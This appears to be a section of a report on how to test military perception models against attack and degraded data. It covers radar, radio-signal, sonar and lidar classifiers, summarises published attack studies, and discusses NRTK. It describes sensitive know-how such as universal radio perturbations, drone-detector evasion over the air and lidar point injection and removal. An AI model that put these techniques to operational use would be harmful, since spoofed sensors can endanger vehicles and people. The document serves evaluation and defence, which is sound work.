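Some radar models use the frequency shifts caused by motion instead of images of the ground. An object moving towards the radar at speed v shifts the echo's frequency by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength, so a truck approaching a 9.6 GHz radar at 15 metres per second shifts it by 960 Hz. Rotors, wheels and swinging arms add smaller shifts, called micro-Doppler. A model can use a spectrogram of these shifts to recognise human movements, for example, or to tell a loaded drone from an empty one. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) examines how robust such models are.

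Pixel attacks on a spectrogram have the same basic fault as those on a radar image. Software usually computes neighbouring columns from overlapping stretches of signal, so an attacker can't change one column without affecting the next. An edit that ignores this overlap may produce a spectrogram that no signal could generate. A realistic attack would change the movement, add a moving reflector or transmit a false echo.

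A track classifier takes a table of positions, speeds and heights over time, a format many business tools could accept. But if a tool adds 20 metres per second to the speed column and leaves the positions alone, the speeds no longer match the positions. To test a model that separates drones from birds, the tool should change the flight path to another one the drone could fly, then recompute every column from the new path.

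### What an enterprise tool would need

Accepting the data is the easiest of the four tests to pass, at least for the classifiers in these studies, which read greyscale amplitude images. Mindgard's older image test or a custom target in Dreadnode could probably query one of these classifiers. A tool that worked closer to the sensor would need complex-valued data and the range, angles, frequency and bandwidth of each recording. Standard formats for this include the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's SICD, for complex images, and CPHD, for the signals before image formation. The enterprise products' published input lists include neither format.

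Simulating an attack that an enemy could deliver takes much more work. The tool would have to describe a reflector by its size, position and direction, or a jammer by its power and waveform, and then reproduce the buyer's own image processing. Lemeire and colleagues had to estimate the pulse length and aircraft speed, among other settings, from similar radars. A military buyer could supply the true values, if the radar's manufacturer agreed. The equations are public, so a vendor could build such a module, but it would need radar engineers. CalypsoAI, which planned to extend its tests to radar in 2022, published no results.

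To test how a model handles degraded data, a buyer can start with Shaya's simple checks, which require no attack: hiding the vehicle, hiding the background, and testing at angles and in places missing from the training data. Any tool with custom scoring could run these checks. They should come first, because an attack success rate means little if the model identifies vehicles by the grass around them.

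The effect on the whole system is the hardest to judge from these studies. MSTAR images come with the vehicle already near the centre, so the classifier never has to search a large scene for it. A radar may also image the same vehicle again from another direction. If the two passes were independent, reflectors that succeed 69.1% of the time would fool the classifier on both about 48% of the time, but the passes may not be independent, as with video frames.

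A physical test with reflectors need not be expensive. Corner reflectors are cheap, and ICEYE and Capella Space both sell images from their radar satellites. Lemeire and colleagues count 48 such satellites operated by ICEYE and seven by Capella Space in June 2025. A buyer could park an old truck in a field, place the reflectors as the software recommends for the chosen satellite, and order images from several angles. As controls, the buyer could order the same images with the reflectors at random positions and with no reflectors. Testing a jammer takes a calibrated transmitter, permission to use it, and an aircraft carrying the buyer's own radar. The aircraft has to fly at two or more ranges so that the tester can see how the model's errors change with the jammer's relative strength.

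## Can the tools test sonar and radio-signal models?

General attack software can fool classifiers of radio signals and ship noise when it edits their data directly. A real attack would first have to travel through air or water, which would weaken, delay and distort it. Researchers have transmitted radio attacks across rooms and measured the results, but the sonar attacks described below were tested only on computers.

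### What a radio model reads

A signals-intelligence unit intercepts transmissions and tries to work out what they are and who sent them. Its receiver records the wave as I/Q pairs. The amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and the phase is the angle of the point (I, Q) around the origin. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same amplitude but opposite phases.

A transmitter sends bits by changing the wave, using a scheme called its modulation. BPSK, one of the simplest schemes, sends 0 and 1 as opposite phases. QPSK uses four phases, 8PSK uses eight, and QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme, which the unit needs in order to turn the wave back into bits. Engineers first developed this kind of recognition for military use, according to *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025).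 An emitter classifier identifies the individual transmitter from the "fingerprint" that tiny hardware flaws leave in its signal.

The attacker is often the sender of the signal. He wants the unit's model to mislabel it, but his own side must still be able to read the message.

### The first attack on a modulation classifier

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked VT-CNN2, a small neural network that reads 128 I/Q pairs and classifies them as one of 11 modulation types. They used RML2016.10a, a public set of 220,000 synthetic signals at 20 noise levels.

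Limits on pixel changes mean little for a radio wave, so they proposed two power ratios:

PSR = P_δ / P_s and PNR = P_δ / P_n

P_δ is the power of the perturbation, P_s the power of the signal and P_n the power of the noise. In decibels, PNR equals PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). A PSR of −10 dB means the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. If the signal is 10 dB stronger than the noise, the PNR is 0 dB, and the perturbation has the same power as the noise.

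Their first attack is white-box and computes a new perturbation for each signal. For every wrong label, the software finds the direction that moves the signal towards that label, then repeatedly halves the range of possible strengths to find the weakest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. It then keeps the weakest of these perturbations. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, the classifier got every signal wrong.

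An enemy couldn't transmit that attack, because he would have to know the exact samples the receiver was about to record and align his perturbation with them. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also built a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many signals. They collected the harmful directions for a set of signals and used principal component analysis to find the direction they had most in common. At a PSR of −10 dB, this pattern halved the classifier's accuracy. It worked nearly as well when they designed it on a different network and shifted it randomly in time.

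This result is stronger than most of the digital image attacks because the attack needs neither the model nor precise timing. But the software added the pattern directly to the receiver's data. The experiment included ordinary noise, but none of the other effects that would change the signal between the attacker's antenna and the receiver.

### Timing, tuning and a readable message

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, distinguish three places an attack can start. An attacker with direct access changes the data inside the eavesdropper's equipment. In a self-protect attack, the sender adds a perturbation to their own transmission. In a cover attack, a separate transmitter sends the perturbation. The researchers tested the first two in simulation against VT-CNN2-style networks.

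They measure strength as E_s/E_j, the energy of each transmitted symbol divided by the energy of the perturbation over the same time. This is the inverse of PSR, so an E_s/E_j of 10 dB and a PSR of −10 dB mean the same attack strength. A buyer who compares two reports needs to check which ratio each one uses, because a higher number means a stronger attack in PSR but a weaker one in E_s/E_j.

With direct access to the model and a signal-to-jamming energy ratio (E_s/E_j) of 10 dB, a simple one-step gradient attack pushed accuracy below random guessing. Plain noise had to be 8 dB stronger, or about six times as powerful, to lower accuracy as much.

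The perturbation in a self-protect attack also reaches the friendly receiver and can cause errors there. Flowers and colleagues therefore measured the bit error rate, the share of bits that this receiver gets wrong. A BPSK sender who attacked at 8 dB needed about 2 dB more transmission power (1.6 times as much) to match the error rate of an unperturbed signal at an SNR of 10 dB. An eavesdropper with an SNR of 10 dB still recognised the signal 20% of the time. When the sender attacked at 4 dB, the classifier almost always failed, but the sender needed about 4 dB more power.

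The attacks cause more bit errors in denser modulation schemes. With QAM16 and an attack at 4 dB, the friendly receiver got about 16% of bits wrong even without noise. In many cases, an attack that strong would hurt the sender's own side more than the eavesdropper. A tool that counts only wrong labels could record such an attack as a success, although no enemy would want to use it.

Small mismatches between transmitter and receiver also weakened the attack. If the eavesdropper's receiver is mistuned by 0.1% of its sampling rate, the phase drifts by about 46 degrees over 128 samples, which raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by about 10%. Starting the recording four samples late raised it by 20% in one case, with an attack at 12 dB. An eavesdropper will almost always make such errors because he has to estimate the transmission's start time and frequency.

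Flowers and colleagues suggest using this as a defence by classifying several copies of the signal, each with a slightly different start time and tuning. If the copies get different labels, the system can treat the signal as suspicious. A test that sends one recording straight to the model and reads one label would miss this protection.

### The attacker's path to the receiver

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, add what radio engineers call the channel, meaning everything that happens to a wave between two antennas. The receiver records

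r = H_t x + H_a δ + n

where x is the sender's signal, δ the attacker's perturbation and n the noise. H_t and H_a describe how the two paths change the strength and phase of each sample. If the attacker's path reverses the phase of a sample, for example, a perturbation designed to push the classifier towards a wrong label pushes it back towards the right one.

In the simulation, an attack that ignored the channel barely worked at low power. Correcting for the channel helped, but the method mattered. Dividing the perturbation by the channel's effect makes it arrive as planned, but wastes power because the attacker has to transmit the most power where the path is weakest. A better attack multiplied the perturbation by the complex conjugate of the channel, which corrects the phase and puts most of the power where the path is strongest.

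In a test with two receivers, the corrected attack worked on the receiver whose channel it was built for but had no effect on the other. Kim and colleagues could fool both at once only with a perturbation built from both channels. A unit with several antennas in different places would therefore be harder to deceive, since the attacker rarely knows where they are.

Removing the attacker's other advantages weakened the attack further. When the attacker knew only the general statistics of the channel and trained on a substitute network with one more layer than the real one, the attack did about as well at high power as one that ignored the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson had found almost no penalty for using a substitute network, but that result may not hold when the signal travels over the air.

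The simulation may also make the attack harder than it would be in practice. The simulated channel can change from one sample to the next, which is why the two corrections gave such different results. A real channel often stays nearly constant over 128 samples, and both corrections would then produce the same perturbation. Testing this would require over-the-air measurements.

### Over-the-air tests

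The most complete recent measurement is of radio-based drone detectors, which find a drone by its control and video signals. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked five object detectors, including four versions of YOLO, that draw boxes on a spectrogram of the 2.4 GHz band. Detectors from the same families find trucks in drone video.

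The researchers' software adds a repeating I/Q waveform to the recorded signal instead of editing the spectrogram. It then computes the spectrogram from the sum, runs the detector, and propagates the gradient back to the waveform. During training it shifts the waveform in time at random, because nobody can synchronise it with the drone. The finished waveform lasts about half a millisecond and plays in a loop. In the digital tests, its power is at most a tenth of the drone signal's power.

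For the physical test, the researchers transmitted this waveform in an office, with the drones 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiving antenna. The waveform was meant to hide one drone, a Mavic 2 Zoom, and leave three others visible. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of missed signals across the five detectors.

| Distance | Target missed without attack | Target missed under attack | Other drones missed under attack |
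|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 3.3–18.3% |

This is good evidence that a perturbation designed in software can still work after passing through a real transmitter, a room and a receiver, and it is stronger than the evidence for any of the radar attacks in the previous section. The attackers had trained on copies of all five types of detector, though not on the exact models they attacked.

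The office test lacks an important control, random noise of the same power. Gazit and colleagues found that such noise had almost no effect in their digital tests, but they do not report transmitting it in the office. The other drones stayed visible, which is evidence against simple jamming. However, those drones could use other channels, so interference concentrated on the target's channel might also have left them visible.

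The drones were also idle and the target stayed on one channel, whereas many drones hop between channels in flight. The experimenters set the transmitter's power to match the level they had used in software, which an attacker without access to the receiver would have to guess. They didn't report a bit error rate, so the test doesn't show whether the operator could still have controlled the drone.

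Longer range could help or hurt the attack. If the drone carries the attack transmitter, the drone's signal and the perturbation weaken equally with distance, so their ratio stays the same, but the receiver's internal noise doesn't weaken. Suppose the drone's signal is 50 dB above the noise at 7 metres and the perturbation is 10 dB below the signal. At 700 metres in open air, both have lost 40 dB, so the perturbation is only as strong as the noise.

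That could be a serious problem for this type of attack. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) includes a simulation that adds noise after the perturbation. With enough noise, universal perturbations did no more harm than ordinary noise, while perturbations made for one known signal still worked. Gazit and colleagues' waveform is universal, so their result at 7 metres is weak evidence of how it would perform at a kilometre.

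### Attacks on emitter classifiers

Tests on emitter classifiers are similarly small. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) used ten off-the-shelf LoRa transmitters, which send small amounts of sensor data over long distances. The attacks made a classifier assign up to 98.9% of packets to a device of the attacker's choice. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used six laboratory radios indoors, without a direct line of sight and at distances of up to 18 metres. The attacker's radio was about two metres from the receiver.

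Many emitter classifiers use only the preamble, the fixed pattern at the start of a transmission, so an attacker can target them without changing the message. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes perturbations confined to the preamble of WiFi signals. The intended receiver still needs the preamble to lock on to the signal, so a tester should check that it can do so with the altered preamble.

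*Replicating the Signature* (2026) reviews earlier studies of attacks that disrupt emitter classifiers and finds that they mainly report success rates without considering the effect on bit errors. A buyer should therefore be wary of a high success rate from these studies unless the bit error rate is reported with it.

A fingerprint can also change without an attack. *Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) uses recordings of radios under ten sets of conditions because temperature, distance and standby time change the hardware's behaviour. A tester who records every transmitter on one afternoon could mistake the effects of the room or the temperature for the fingerprint, much as the radar classifiers learned the grass around the tanks.

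Modulation research has a similar weakness in its data. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) still relies on the synthetic signals and the network that Sadeghi and Larsson used seven years earlier. A small team can run live tests without an attack. In *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR*, Padhya, Acharya and colleagues (2025) report 93.48% accuracy for their classifier and describe trying it on broadcasts from an FM transmitter they had built. A buyer needs this kind of baseline from its own receivers to interpret an attack success rate.

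### What a sonar model hears

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the listener's position. A passive classifier tries to recognise a vessel from the noise of its engine, propeller and hull.

Most sonar and radio-signal models take a spectrogram as input. To make one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, measures the energy at each frequency in each window, and converts it to decibels. *Advancing underwater acoustic target recognition via adaptive data pruning and smoothness-inducing regularization* (2023) compares three types of spectrogram that space the frequencies differently. As with radar spectrograms, changing a single cell may result in a spectrogram that doesn't match any real signal.

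The sea changes the sound before it reaches the hydrophone (an underwater microphone). Some of the sound travels straight there, and some reflects off the surface or the seabed and arrives later, an effect called multipath. Sound travels at about 1,525 metres a second in seawater, so a 500 Hz tone has a wavelength of about three metres. If one path is 1.5 metres longer than another, the two copies of that tone largely cancel, while the copies of a 1,000 Hz tone reinforce each other. (If a reflection flips the wave, the reverse happens.) Which frequencies cancel changes as the ship moves. Wind, rain, sea life and other ships also add ambient noise.

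Two public sets of recordings dominate the research:

| Dataset | Recordings | Labels | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar | 90 recordings, nearly 3 hours | 11 vessel types | Distance, depth, location, wind speed |
| DeepShip | 47 hours from 265 ships | Cargo ship, passenger ship, tanker, tug | None |

These details come from *Underwater-Art* (2023). The vessels are civilian, so neither set can test how well a model recognises a submarine or a frigate. ShipsEar also has only 90 recordings. If a developer cuts them into thousands of short clips and divides the clips at random, clips of the same ship on the same day will end up in both the training and the test data, and the model can score well by memorising the recordings. *DEMONet* (2024) notes that most earlier studies didn't disclose how they divided the data, so their accuracy figures are hard to compare or trust.

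ShipsEar's extra information gives testers a simple way to check how a model handles degraded data: they can train it on nearby ships in light wind and test it on distant ships in strong wind. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies the influence of such factors. The title could easily mislead someone searching for security tests, because "adversarial" here refers to a training method, not an attack.

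### Attacks on sonar models

The earliest attack on a ship-noise classifier appears to be in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), which claims to be the first work to introduce such attacks to the field. The attacks fooled leading networks by perturbing the spectrograms of real underwater recordings. Because the perturbation was digital, the results show that the models are fragile but not what sound an enemy would have to play to fool them.

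*Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, addresses that harder question. In its scenario, a submarine tries to pass a fixed listening device while a separate loudspeaker plays a sound designed to make the device's classifier report no submarine. The software simulates how the sounds of the submarine and loudspeaker spread through the water, computes the spectrogram the device would record, and adjusts the loudspeaker's sound, using only frequencies a real loudspeaker could produce.

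They tried this on three image networks retrained on spectrograms. With the loudspeaker, accuracy fell from between 95.88% and 97.75% to zero for two networks and 0.125% (one of 800 spectrograms) for the third. In one example, the added sound had about a tenth of the amplitude of the submarine's sound, but the network's confidence that a submarine was present fell from 99.0% to 0.01%.

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

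- The "submarine" was a single steady tone of up to 400 Hz, and the harmless vessels were single tones above that. Real ship noise is far more complex.
- The water was a flat square 100 metres across, without a surface or a seabed, so there was no multipath.
- The loudspeaker sat about eight metres from the submarine, exactly on the line between it and the listening device. An intruder would have to know where the device was.
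- The software designed a new sound for each one-second recording, including the random noise in it. A real attacker can't know the noise in advance.

Bassett and colleagues list finding a universal sound, one that works whatever the noise, as future work. They also don't report a control in which the loudspeaker played an ordinary sound of the same strength. Their study supports the narrower conclusion that sound obeying the laws of wave motion can in principle fool such a network with very little power.

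The survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) describes an attack on side-scan sonar, a type of active sonar that builds a picture of the seabed from echoes. The attack follows a model of how surfaces scatter sound, so it is closer to the scattering-point attacks on radar than to a pixel attack. According to the survey, it improved classifiers' robustness more than three standard pixel attacks did.

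None of these public studies played an attack through real water to a sonar classifier, though navies may have done so in secret. The evidence for sonar is therefore weaker than for radio, where researchers have at least transmitted attacks across a room.

### A voice test is not a sonar test

Commercial audio tests, such as Palo Alto Networks' audio mode, check whether an assistant obeys spoken or hidden commands. In speech recognition research, an attack succeeds if the software transcribes the attacker's words. A ship classifier instead outputs a label such as "tanker" or "tug", so the tester needs to know the correct label.

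The WAV format doesn't solve this problem, because it only stores a wave as a list of numbers. Some radio software saves I/Q data as a WAV file, with I in one channel and Q in the other. A speech tool might accept that file but mix the channels into one, which destroys the phase information, so its result would be for a different signal from the one the radio received.

However, speech researchers have solved a problem that sonar testers also face. A command played from a loudspeaker must still work after echoes and background noise distort it on the way to the microphone (*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, 2019). *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) handles the echoes by training each attack on many room impulse responses, which record how a room changes a single sharp click. This is again expectation over transformation, but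 the training varies the room instead of the camera angle.

Sonar testers could do the same with impulse responses from the sea. They couldn't reuse the room responses, because echoes from a surface and a seabed tens of metres apart arrive at different times from echoes in a room, and change with depth, temperature and the ship's position. They would have to measure or compute the responses for the waters where the system will operate.

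### What a general attack library can contribute

Much of the code in a general library would still be useful. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) tests modulation classifiers with projected gradient descent and three other standard attacks, all borrowed from image research. Gazit and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent, and Bassett and colleagues used a standard optimiser. The table shows which parts a tester could keep and which they would have to add.

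| Part of the tool | Reusable? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a harmful perturbation | Yes | It should change the wave, not the finished spectrogram |
| Random shifts in time | Yes | Little |
| Limit on the change | Partly | A power ratio at the receiver replaces a limit on each number |
| Control with equal-power noise | Yes | Little |
| Path from attacker to sensor | No | Radio needs fading, noise and tuning errors; sonar needs multipath and ambient noise |
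| Scoring | Partly | Radio also needs bit errors; sonar needs labels for a whole passage of a ship |

A tool's default limit on the size of a perturbation can be too high for radio signals. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the free library discussed earlier, by default lets Square Attack change each number by up to 0.3. On the scale that Flowers and colleagues use, changing every I and Q value by 0.079 gives an E_s/E_j of 10 dB. Changing them by 0.3 would make the perturbation about 1.4 times as powerful as the signal. The classifier would probably fail, but so would the friendly receiver, and the attack would amount to jamming.

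No enterprise product lists I/Q data among its published inputs, but Dreadnode's custom targets could still reach a radio or sonar classifier. The customer's connecting function could also apply the channel's effects to each perturbation before passing it to the model. Even a simple black-box attack could then search for signals that remain effective after passing through the channel. The customer would have to supply the channel measurements and the scoring.

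Testing a sonar model can be fast even when it includes simulating how sound travels through water. Simulating the water's effect took Bassett and colleagues several seconds for each trial sound. Because sound waves add together, they could compute the effect once and reuse it for every later trial, which made each step roughly 70 to 140 times faster. They produced about 2,400 attack sounds in a few hours. This method requires a listening device that stays still, so it would suit a sensor on the seabed but not an array towed behind a ship.

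## Do the tools cover spoofed sensors and degraded data?

A perception model can miss a truck because an enemy has optimised a pattern to fool the model, because a sensor has received a false signal, or because the data are poor. The operator sees an empty road in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. An optimised pattern requires changes to the model. A false signal requires a better sensor or a cross-check with another one. Poor data require broader training data or a rule for when to stop trusting the output.

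| Condition | Military example | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack on the model | A computed pattern on a truck's roof hides it from a drone's detector | Film the truck with the pattern, with an ordinary marking of the same size, and with neither |
| False signal to the sensor | A roadside laser makes an unmanned supply vehicle's lidar lose an obstacle | Fire a laser at the real lidar and inspect its raw points before the model processes them |
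| Poor data | Haze or vibration blurs a drone's view of a road | Worsen labelled frames step by step, then compare with frames recorded in real haze |

The quickest way to tell a sensor failure from a model failure is to check the data that reached the model. Retraining the detector won't recover a truck that is missing from the lidar's raw points. But if a person can plainly see the truck in the image and the detector misses it, the fault lies with the model. An enemy can also combine attacks on the sensor and the model, as an early laser attack on driving software did.

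### Laser attacks on lidar

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay, so an error of one nanosecond moves a point by about 15 centimetres. The receiver can't distinguish a genuine echo from another pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while it is listening. A typical spoofer has a light sensor that picks up the lidar's pulses, a generator that sets the delay, and a laser that fires back.

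Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, spoofed a VLP-16, an older Velodyne lidar, indoors. They tried to make Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, detect a false obstacle about five metres ahead. Spoofing a wall or another simple shape never worked, because the false points covered only 8 degrees of the view. With white-box access to Apollo's model, they searched for arrangements of points that the laser could produce and the model would mistake for an obstacle. An ordinary optimiser succeeded about 30% of the time, and adding a wider search of possible positions raised that to about 75%. The false obstacle made Apollo brake hard or wait indefinitely at a junction, though this was shown only in a simulator.

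Better equipment made the optimisation unnecessary. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the spoofer's lens and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points into the same type of lidar from 2 to 10 metres away. Earlier attempts to create a false object had used about 200 points, although the best earlier spoofer, built to remove objects, had moved about 4,000. A nearby car produces roughly 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so the attacker could reproduce one in full without exploiting a weakness in the model.

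*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a black-box spoofing attack that succeeded about 80% of the time, and a new detector design that cut this to 2.3%. Sato and colleagues warn that such defences may fail against better spoofing equipment, because they rely on the spoofer being unable to fake a realistic object.

Newer lidars changed the result again, because many vary the time between pulses at random or give their pulses a fingerprint that the receiver checks. Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven models and could inject a shape of their choosing only on the VLP-16. Another old model fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance.

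The researchers fired rapid, untimed pulses at the five newer lidar models and counted the false points. One model recorded 28 and another 19,182, although both randomise their timing. A buyer therefore can't tell how well a lidar resists spoofing just from seeing timing randomisation listed on its data sheet.

Removing an object takes less control than adding a fake one. If the attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does, false returns can replace nearly all the genuine ones in the part of the view the laser covers. The points on a real car then scatter to random distances. Sato and colleagues could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough for five cars, without knowing the lidar's timing. The attack uses a false signal, but its effect on the model is closer to that of very poor data.

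These were short-range tests on a stationary lidar. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a moving car. An infrared camera located the car's lidar by the laser light it emitted, and a motor kept the spoofer pointed at it. The spoofer could aim at a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away, and the removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car came within its 20-metre braking distance. Earlier experiments had reached at most 15 metres and 5 km/h.

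Pulse fingerprinting had largely stopped the first removal attack. A revised attack, which used some knowledge of when the lidar scans each direction, removed at least 96% of the points within its reach. In a separate test, a car running the open-source driving software Autoware crashed into a mock parked car that the attack had hidden. The researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, so a vehicle bouncing across a field would be much harder to aim at.

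Work from 2026 is consistent with this split between injecting false shapes and removing real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes pulse randomisation as an effective defence against injected shapes. Researchers are still looking for an effective defence against removal. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the false points look statistically the same as real ones, so software that receives only the points has almost nothing to rebuild the scene from. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a chip that picks new random settings for every shot, because adaptive attacks still defeat fingerprints based on timing alone.

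### Checking one sensor against another

A false signal often contradicts other data that the attacker can't alter. *D-SLAMSpoof* proposes a defence for vehicles that use lidar to work out their own position. The defence compares the lidar data with readings from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation directly. If false lidar points made a stationary vehicle appear to move two metres sideways in a tenth of a second, the movement would require an acceleration of at least 400 metres per second squared, about 40 times gravity, and the inertial sensors would show no such acceleration. A slow false drift of a few centimetres a second would be harder to catch, because inertial estimates drift too.

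Which attack works depends on how the vehicle combines its sensors. If it stops only when its camera and lidar both detect an obstacle, a false wall in the lidar data won't stop it, but erasing a real obstacle from that data can cause a crash. If either sensor alone can stop the vehicle, the false wall works and the erasure fails. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues trace an erased object to a collision only where the fusion relies mainly on lidar and the spoofing is almost continuous.

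A third sensor allows a majority vote. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, points out that a printed patch on a vehicle wouldn't fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. To win the vote, an enemy would need separate attacks on at least two of the three sensors to work at the same time.

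Sensors can still fail together without any attack. The RAND report's example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. By RAND's count, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

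An object that is unusual for one model may be unusual for all of them, especially if their training data have the same gaps. Weather can also cause shared errors. Thick fog, for example, degrades both camera and lidar data because both sensors depend on light. A test of fusion should therefore include conditions that affect several sensors at once, as well as attacks on each sensor.

### Decoys, smoke and netting

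Decoys don't fit any row of the table. When a drone films an inflatable tank, the camera works properly, the picture is clear, and the detector classifies the object as a tank because it looks like one. An attack-simulation product would count this as an error only if the tester had labelled the object as a decoy.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND distinguish hiding, which makes the model miss real targets, from deception, which makes it report false ones. Deception works by using up analysts' time. If analysts can check 60 detections an hour and decoys raise the total from 40 to 200, most of the real vehicles will go unchecked. The useful measures are false detections per hour and the delay before a person confirms a real target, and an attack success rate includes neither. The defender can at least collect pictures of the decoys and train the model on them.

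Other sensors often help expose decoys too. An inflatable tank has no hot engine, so it may look wrong in a thermal image unless the enemy adds a heater. Its radar echo will also differ from a steel vehicle's unless the decoy carries reflectors. Heaters and reflectors both make the decoy more expensive.

An enemy can use smoke to degrade sensor data at a chosen time and place. Smoke can hide a vehicle from a camera and give a lidar false surfaces, while radar waves a few centimetres long pass through it with little loss. Netting breaks up a vehicle's outline for people and may do the same for a model. Both methods are old and cheap, and neither requires any knowledge of the detector. A tool that only pastes computed patterns into frames won't measure their effect, but a buyer can test it by filming the same vehicles with and without smoke or netting.

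### How NRTK worsens a picture

The best-documented public tool for poor camera data is the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), free software from the American company Kitware. Version 1.0 came out in April. According to NRTK (2026), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the toolkit, which is meant for testing vision models without collecting large amounts of new data. Kitware also offers it as one of several tools for evaluating military AI.

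NRTK alters labelled frames in ways that correspond to a physical cause. For optics, it uses pyBSM, an open-source physics model of how a camera gathers light, so the tester can enter a focal length, lens aperture and pixel size. Each pixel covers a strip of ground Rp/f wide, where R is the distance, p the pixel size and f the focal length, so halving the focal length would shrink the truck in the earlier drone example from 154 pixels to 77.

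For motion, the tester enters the camera's vibration as an angle. NRTK's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk* gives 0.0003 radians as light vibration and 0.001 as heavy. From 400 metres, those angles correspond to 12 and 40 centimetres on the ground. If each pixel covers 5.2 centimetres, the blur has a standard deviation of about two pixels for light vibration and nearly eight for heavy. The heavier blur would hardly affect a truck 154 pixels long, but it would obscure much of the detail in a one-metre marking on the truck's roof.

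For the atmosphere, NRTK can simulate turbulence and haze. The standard formula for haze is

I = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

J is a pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance and β is the density of the haze. Suppose a truck has a brightness of 0.2, the road behind it has a brightness of 0.5, and β is 0.0025 per metre. At 400 metres, haze reduces the difference in brightness between them from 0.30 to 0.11. At one kilometre, the difference is about 0.02, so the truck is almost invisible.

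NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* lets the tester set an overall strength, a sky colour and a map of distances. By default, it treats everything in the frame as equally far away, which is reasonable for a drone camera pointing straight down. When the camera points towards the horizon, the default puts too much haze on near vehicles relative to far ones, so the tester needs to supply the distances.

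### Reading an accuracy-against-severity curve

NRTK can produce a series of altered copies of the test images, increasing one setting, such as haze, step by step. The tester runs the model on each set and plots its accuracy against the severity, which reveals more than testing on a single hazy image. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* describes using this method to find where a model stops performing reliably.

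The numbers below are invented. They give the share of trucks that two detectors find at a fixed confidence threshold.

| Haze strength | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | 92% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 71% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 68% |
| 2.0 | 24% | 51% |

A buyer who tested only clear frames would choose A, but B finds more trucks once haze strength exceeds about 0.6. If the mission requires the detector to find at least 75% of trucks, linear interpolation between the points gives a maximum haze strength of about 0.9 for A and about 1.2 for B.

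The better choice depends on the weather where the drone will fly. If flights are either in clear air or in haze of strength 1.5, B finds more trucks overall when more than about 18% of them are hazy. The tester should also plot false alarms, since B might keep detecting trucks in haze by drawing boxes around every dark smudge.

The number of trucks also matters because it affects the margin of error. With 100 trucks at each step, a score near 75% has a margin of about 8 points either way, as large as the gap between the detectors at a strength of 1.0. With 1,000 trucks, the margin is less than 3 points.

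### What the simulation leaves out

NRTK's haze module approximates only scattered light. According to its documentation, it doesn't model the full physics or the way haze affects each wavelength differently. The toolkit also starts from a finished image, and one shot on a clear day lacks the exposure adjustment and possible loss of focus that real haze would have caused in the camera.

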